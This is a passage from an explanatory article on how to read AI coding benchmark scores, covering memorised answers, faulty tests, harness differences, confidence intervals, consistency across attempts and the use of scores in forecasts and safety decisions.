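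Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores show no similar acceleration. This can happen because, when further experiments bring smaller and smaller improvements, reaching a slightly better score can take much more computing.

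Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private, so models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers. But there are only eight tasks, and with about three experts for each, a different group might have set a higher standard. Each task also comes with a fixed problem and a score, so a model never has to decide what is worth studying. And AI research is the field that model developers know best, so they can easily build training environments for it.

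## How to read a coding benchmark score

In the week ending 5 September 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each launched a model and published its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that each involve adding a new feature to an existing project. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the scores: 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

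OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in software engineering. Its September launch is a better example than the November announcement of its successor, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, because four companies reported the same benchmark at once.

### What the tasks contain

DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average. SWE-bench Verified's are far smaller. According to Brand and Denain, they change an average of 5 lines in tasks rated as taking under 15 minutes and 14 lines in those rated as taking up to an hour. Those ratings may be optimistic, since engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes when METR had them do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks. A high DeepSWE score is therefore good evidence that a model can build a substantial, well-described feature, but poor evidence of how it handles vague requests or whether it will get stuck in a loop between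 two bugs, as in Sutskever's example.

The next thing to check is how much the model practised on similar tasks. Outsiders can't tell for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI publishes no detailed account of its training environments. DeepSWE came out in late May, according to the website Noqta, so developers had about three months to build similar training environments. Such practice can make a ranking misleading. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* tested several models on a new set of Django-based tasks. Some of the models had been trained on recorded attempts at SWE-bench tasks. Rankings often didn't carry over to the new tasks, even though nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django.

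### Public answers and faulty tests

Developers sometimes admit in footnotes that a model may have memorised a benchmark's public answers. Ganhotra quotes one from the GPT-5.5 launch ("labs have noted evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro) and a similar one from Anthropic. A second score that excludes the suspect tasks is more useful than these footnotes.

If memory inflates models' scores, they should do better on older tasks, which is easy to check. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found no clear sign of this among the ten best SWE-bench Verified submissions (a correlation of −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero). But most of the fixes were probably public before developers trained any of those models, so age is a weak test here. DeepSWE is much newer, which limits exposure but doesn't rule it out for a model launched in September.

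A reader should also look for an independent audit of the tests. *TestJack* describes an automated audit that writes new tests for solutions that have passed the original ones. A new test counts only if it checks something in the instructions and the reference solution passes it. These tests exposed faults in 7.6% of passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. If the last figure applied to GPT-6 Astra, its DeepSWE score would fall from 74.1% to about 42%. The correction may be smaller, since the audited solutions came from other runs and a stronger model may miss fewer requirements.

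Datacurve released DeepSWE with an audit that found SWE-Bench Pro had graded about a third of attempts wrongly, but DeepSWE evidently wasn't a sound replacement.

### Harness, effort and attempts

The four companies tested their models under different and only partly disclosed conditions, and took many of their rivals' scores from elsewhere. Google and Meta used the public DeepSWE leaderboard, while OpenAI's table repeats a whole row of Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from Anthropic's. Marie accepts quoting a published score when the conditions match, but a company may tune the set-up for its own model and compare the result with older or lower-effort runs of its rivals. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's.

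GPT-6 Astra's launch is an even clearer example, though not from coding. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model got this score with OpenAI's own harness and scored 62.7% with the standard one. The higher score shows what the model can do with the right software around it, and the lower one allows a fairer comparison with other models.

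A model's score depends on the harness, and readers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount because the effect differs between models. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine harnesses, whereas the thirty best submissions were only 8.8 points apart. One harness scored higher than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lower with GPT-4o. Some of this variation comes from differences in the teams' effort and from changes to the harnesses between submissions.

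*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a SWE-bench run that used the same harness for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, but as Willison points out, it doesn't measure the quality of the developers' own harnesses. Someone choosing a tool should care most about the combination of model and harness they will use.

Epoch AI's account of its own SWE-bench Verified runs is a good example of full disclosure. It lists the tools and token limits, makes the prompt available, and explains how Epoch AI stops models from looking up the real fix. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the rest don't run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness and other settings in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so its earlier results aren't comparable with the later ones.

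The number of attempts per task matters too. GPT-6 Astra's score of 74.1% is probably an average over several attempts at each one, because no whole number of solved tasks out of 113 gives that percentage (83 would be 73.5% and 84 would be 74.3%). That average could mean that the model always solves about three quarters of the tasks, or that it solves every task about three quarters of the time. A user can learn which jobs to hand over in the first case, but needs to check every result carefully in the second.

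### Newer and private tasks

All four models also appear in the results for Specific Labs' Real-SWE, the benchmark of ten tasks based on private business code.

| Model | DeepSWE, at launch | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 31.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 38.8% |

Of the four models, the best on DeepSWE came last on Real-SWE, and the worst on DeepSWE came first. Unequal drops like these can be a sign of targeted training, but ten tasks are far too few to show that. GPT-6 Astra came second on both, which at least suggests that its DeepSWE score isn't a fluke.

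Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which measures how code quality declines as a model keeps adding to a project, gives less support to the claim of a new state of the art. GPT-6 Astra met the strict standard at 16.3% of 196 checkpoints and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 14.3%, with both models run in OpenAI's Codex harness at the same effort setting. On the "core" standard, the older model scored slightly higher, 70.9% to 69.4%.

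### How large a lead has to be

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its makers might have chosen, so luck affects every score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for a score p on n independent tasks, each attempted once:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends 3.5 points either way. For a score of 74.1% on 113 tasks, the interval extends 8.1 points either way, from about 66% to 82%, a range that includes all four companies' DeepSWE scores. Muse Spark's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better coding model.

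Running each task several times narrows the confidence interval because it reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per task narrow the interval by about 30%, and no number of attempts can narrow it by more than 42%.

The formula gives too small a standard error when tasks are related. Django supplies 231 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, and a model that knows Django well will tend to do well on many of them. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

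Comparing two models task by task is more precise than comparing their totals. Suppose (with invented numbers) that model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 385. From the totals alone, A's lead is 3.0 points, give or take 5.1, and could easily be luck. But if we also know that A alone solved 30 tasks and B alone solved 15, the models had the same result on the other 455. The uncertainty then shrinks to 2.6 points, so A is probably better. As a rule of thumb, luck is an unlikely explanation when the lead, counted in tasks, exceeds 1.96 times the square root of the number of tasks on which the models differ. Here that is 1.96 × √45, or about 13, and A leads by 15.

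Even this method can't rank the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Liu and colleagues compared each of the thirty best submissions with the next one down, and none of the 29 differences was statistically significant. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so their results differed on only 164 tasks. Detecting a significant difference between a typical pair of neighbours near the top would take about 26,000 similar tasks. On the full SWE-bench, which has more tasks and submissions that vary much more in ability, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

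### Getting it right every time

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each variant in a family four times.

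The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. GPT-6 Astra fell from 96.8% to 83.4%. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 tries right on only about 59% of questions (0.968^16), so its errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Models with similar single-try scores can therefore differ much more in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Reliability also varied with effort, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the strict measure at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting.

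The exam contains no software projects, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, so its percentages don't transfer to coding. Its questions were also chosen from those that at least one model had got wrong. Individual people answered only 90.8% of the main questions correctly, so many of them would also fall well short of 16 out of 16. But the method would carry over easily, because a developer that already runs each coding task several times could report how many tasks its model solves on every attempt.

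### A score that stands out

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half the variation in scores to a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Some of this correlation is trivial, because a 2025 model will beat a 2019 one on almost any test.

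Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into an index of general capability, which can be used to estimate a model's score on each benchmark. A score far above that estimate might reflect targeted training or a real speciality. Claude models have scored above their general level in software engineering across most generations, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). That looks like a speciality, since it appears on a group of benchmarks and fits Anthropic's focus on coding. A jump on a single benchmark, with no improvement on similar ones, would look more like targeted training.

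*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked across the field for signs that developers optimize models for the benchmarks they report. It compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks that leading developers report with the same models' ability on other benchmarks. The difference was not much larger than a random split of the benchmarks would produce, which counts against the idea that developers improve only the scores they advertise. But an average over many models can hide a few exceptions, and training for a reported benchmark may also raise scores on unreported benchmarks of the same type.

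The common factor may come from one underlying ability that improves everything, or from developers training models separately in every area at once. Scores would rise together either way, but if separate training is the cause, they would be a poor guide to work that no developer had trained for. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate training.

### An audit trail, and the trouble with private tests

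In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what precautions were taken against leaks, and what remains uncertain. The leaderboard would also give a separate score for any subset of tasks that is cleaner than the rest. He criticises OpenAI for not publishing which SWE-Bench Pro tasks it had judged broken, because without that list nobody else can calculate a score that excludes them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comes closer to his proposal, since it reports how many tasks were repaired or discarded for each type of fault.

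He would apply the same standard to private benchmarks, which developers increasingly report. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it checked them, and reported no results for other companies' models. Keeping tasks private protects them from memorisation, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tests or noticing that the tasks happen to suit the owner's model.

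Publishing a full audit trail would help future models pass the tests, because it would reveal the unstated details that the tests require. Kelly and colleagues compromised by releasing 112 of their 544 questions. Readers can judge the style and quality of that sample, but they have to trust the team about the other 432. Giving independent auditors access to the hidden questions would reduce the need for trust.

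### Testing on past work

A team can avoid many of these problems by testing models on jobs its own programmers have already finished. For each job, it restores the code to its earlier state, removes the later history, and gives the model the request as a colleague wrote it. The project's tests can check the result. The team should also include some jobs that came without tests, because otherwise its selection will have the same bias towards tidy, testable changes as SWE-bench. Programmers should review the results of those jobs without knowing which model wrote them.

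Liu and colleagues advise running each model in the harness the team will use, saving every code change and test report, and deciding beforehand how to count runs that time out. They also recommend adding new tasks as the old ones become too easy.

Small sets of tasks can reveal only large differences. With 100 tasks and separate samples, the smallest gap a team can reliably detect is about 17 points. Task-by-task comparison helps here too. If, in a set of 40 tasks, model A solves 10 that model B fails and B solves 2 that A fails, that is enough to prefer A. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the simple interval formula breaks down on such small sets. If a model passes 20 tasks out of 20, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, whereas the more suitable Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library that produces intervals and comparisons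 from a table of results.

### Forecasts and safety decisions

An error in benchmark scores misleads forecasters more if it grows than if it stays constant, because they need to know how quickly models are improving. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and when the index was launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model can complete in METR's tests. These figures imply a doubling about every 4.3 months. If increasingly targeted training supplied 4 of the 14 points, the real doubling time would be 6 months. Benchmarks that are too easy make progress look slower, because scores can't rise much above 95% however much the models improve. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which summarises how Anthropic uses its own version of the index to look for acceleration, most of the benchmarks were below Claude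 Mythos Preview's level, which made its score more uncertain.

Developers also use test results to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI has said that it tracks skills like those tested by SWE-bench Verified as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of whether a model could speed up AI development itself. An inflated score could delay a harmless model, but a score that is too low is more dangerous, and a weak harness or unfair tests can easily produce one. A safety team that had tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only with the standard harness would have recorded a score 37 points below what the model could achieve.

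The right measure also depends on the decision. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs to know what share of tasks it completes on every attempt. Someone assessing whether a model could break into a computer network should check whether it succeeds at least once in many attempts, because an attacker can keep trying.
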